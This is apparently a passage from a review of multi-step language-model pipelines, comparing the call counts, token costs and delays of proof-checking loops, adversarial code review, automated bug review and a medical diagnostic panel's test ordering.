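Huang and Yang's pipeline needs at least seven calls to accept a proof: one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it. Each unsuccessful round adds a check, a revision and possibly a review of the bug report. The program can run the final five checks at the same time, but it can't start a revision until it has the bug report. Huang and Yang restart the process several times to get a correct solution.

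Adversarial Review can take ten sequential calls before a single edit, because the reviewer and critic alternate for up to five turns each. Qiu and Gill suggest using the loop only when the main agent is unsure or a change affects risky code. The loop may waste computation on easy tasks and encourage unnecessary edits on narrow ones.

Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs in a single review, with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. A larger token budget mostly reduced false alarms. The test contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it may leave out those that are hardest to detect. As the reviewer's computation decreased, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

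In medicine, the cost of running the model hardly matters, since Nori and colleagues estimate it at about $0.15 per case, compared with thousands of dollars for tests. Delay matters more, because a real patient would have to wait for each result if the model ordered tests one at a time. On 56 cases, the panel was right 83.9% of the time whether it ordered tests in batches or one at a time. Ordering them one at a time lowered the average cost from $5,084 to $3,991, since each result could make the next test unnecessary.
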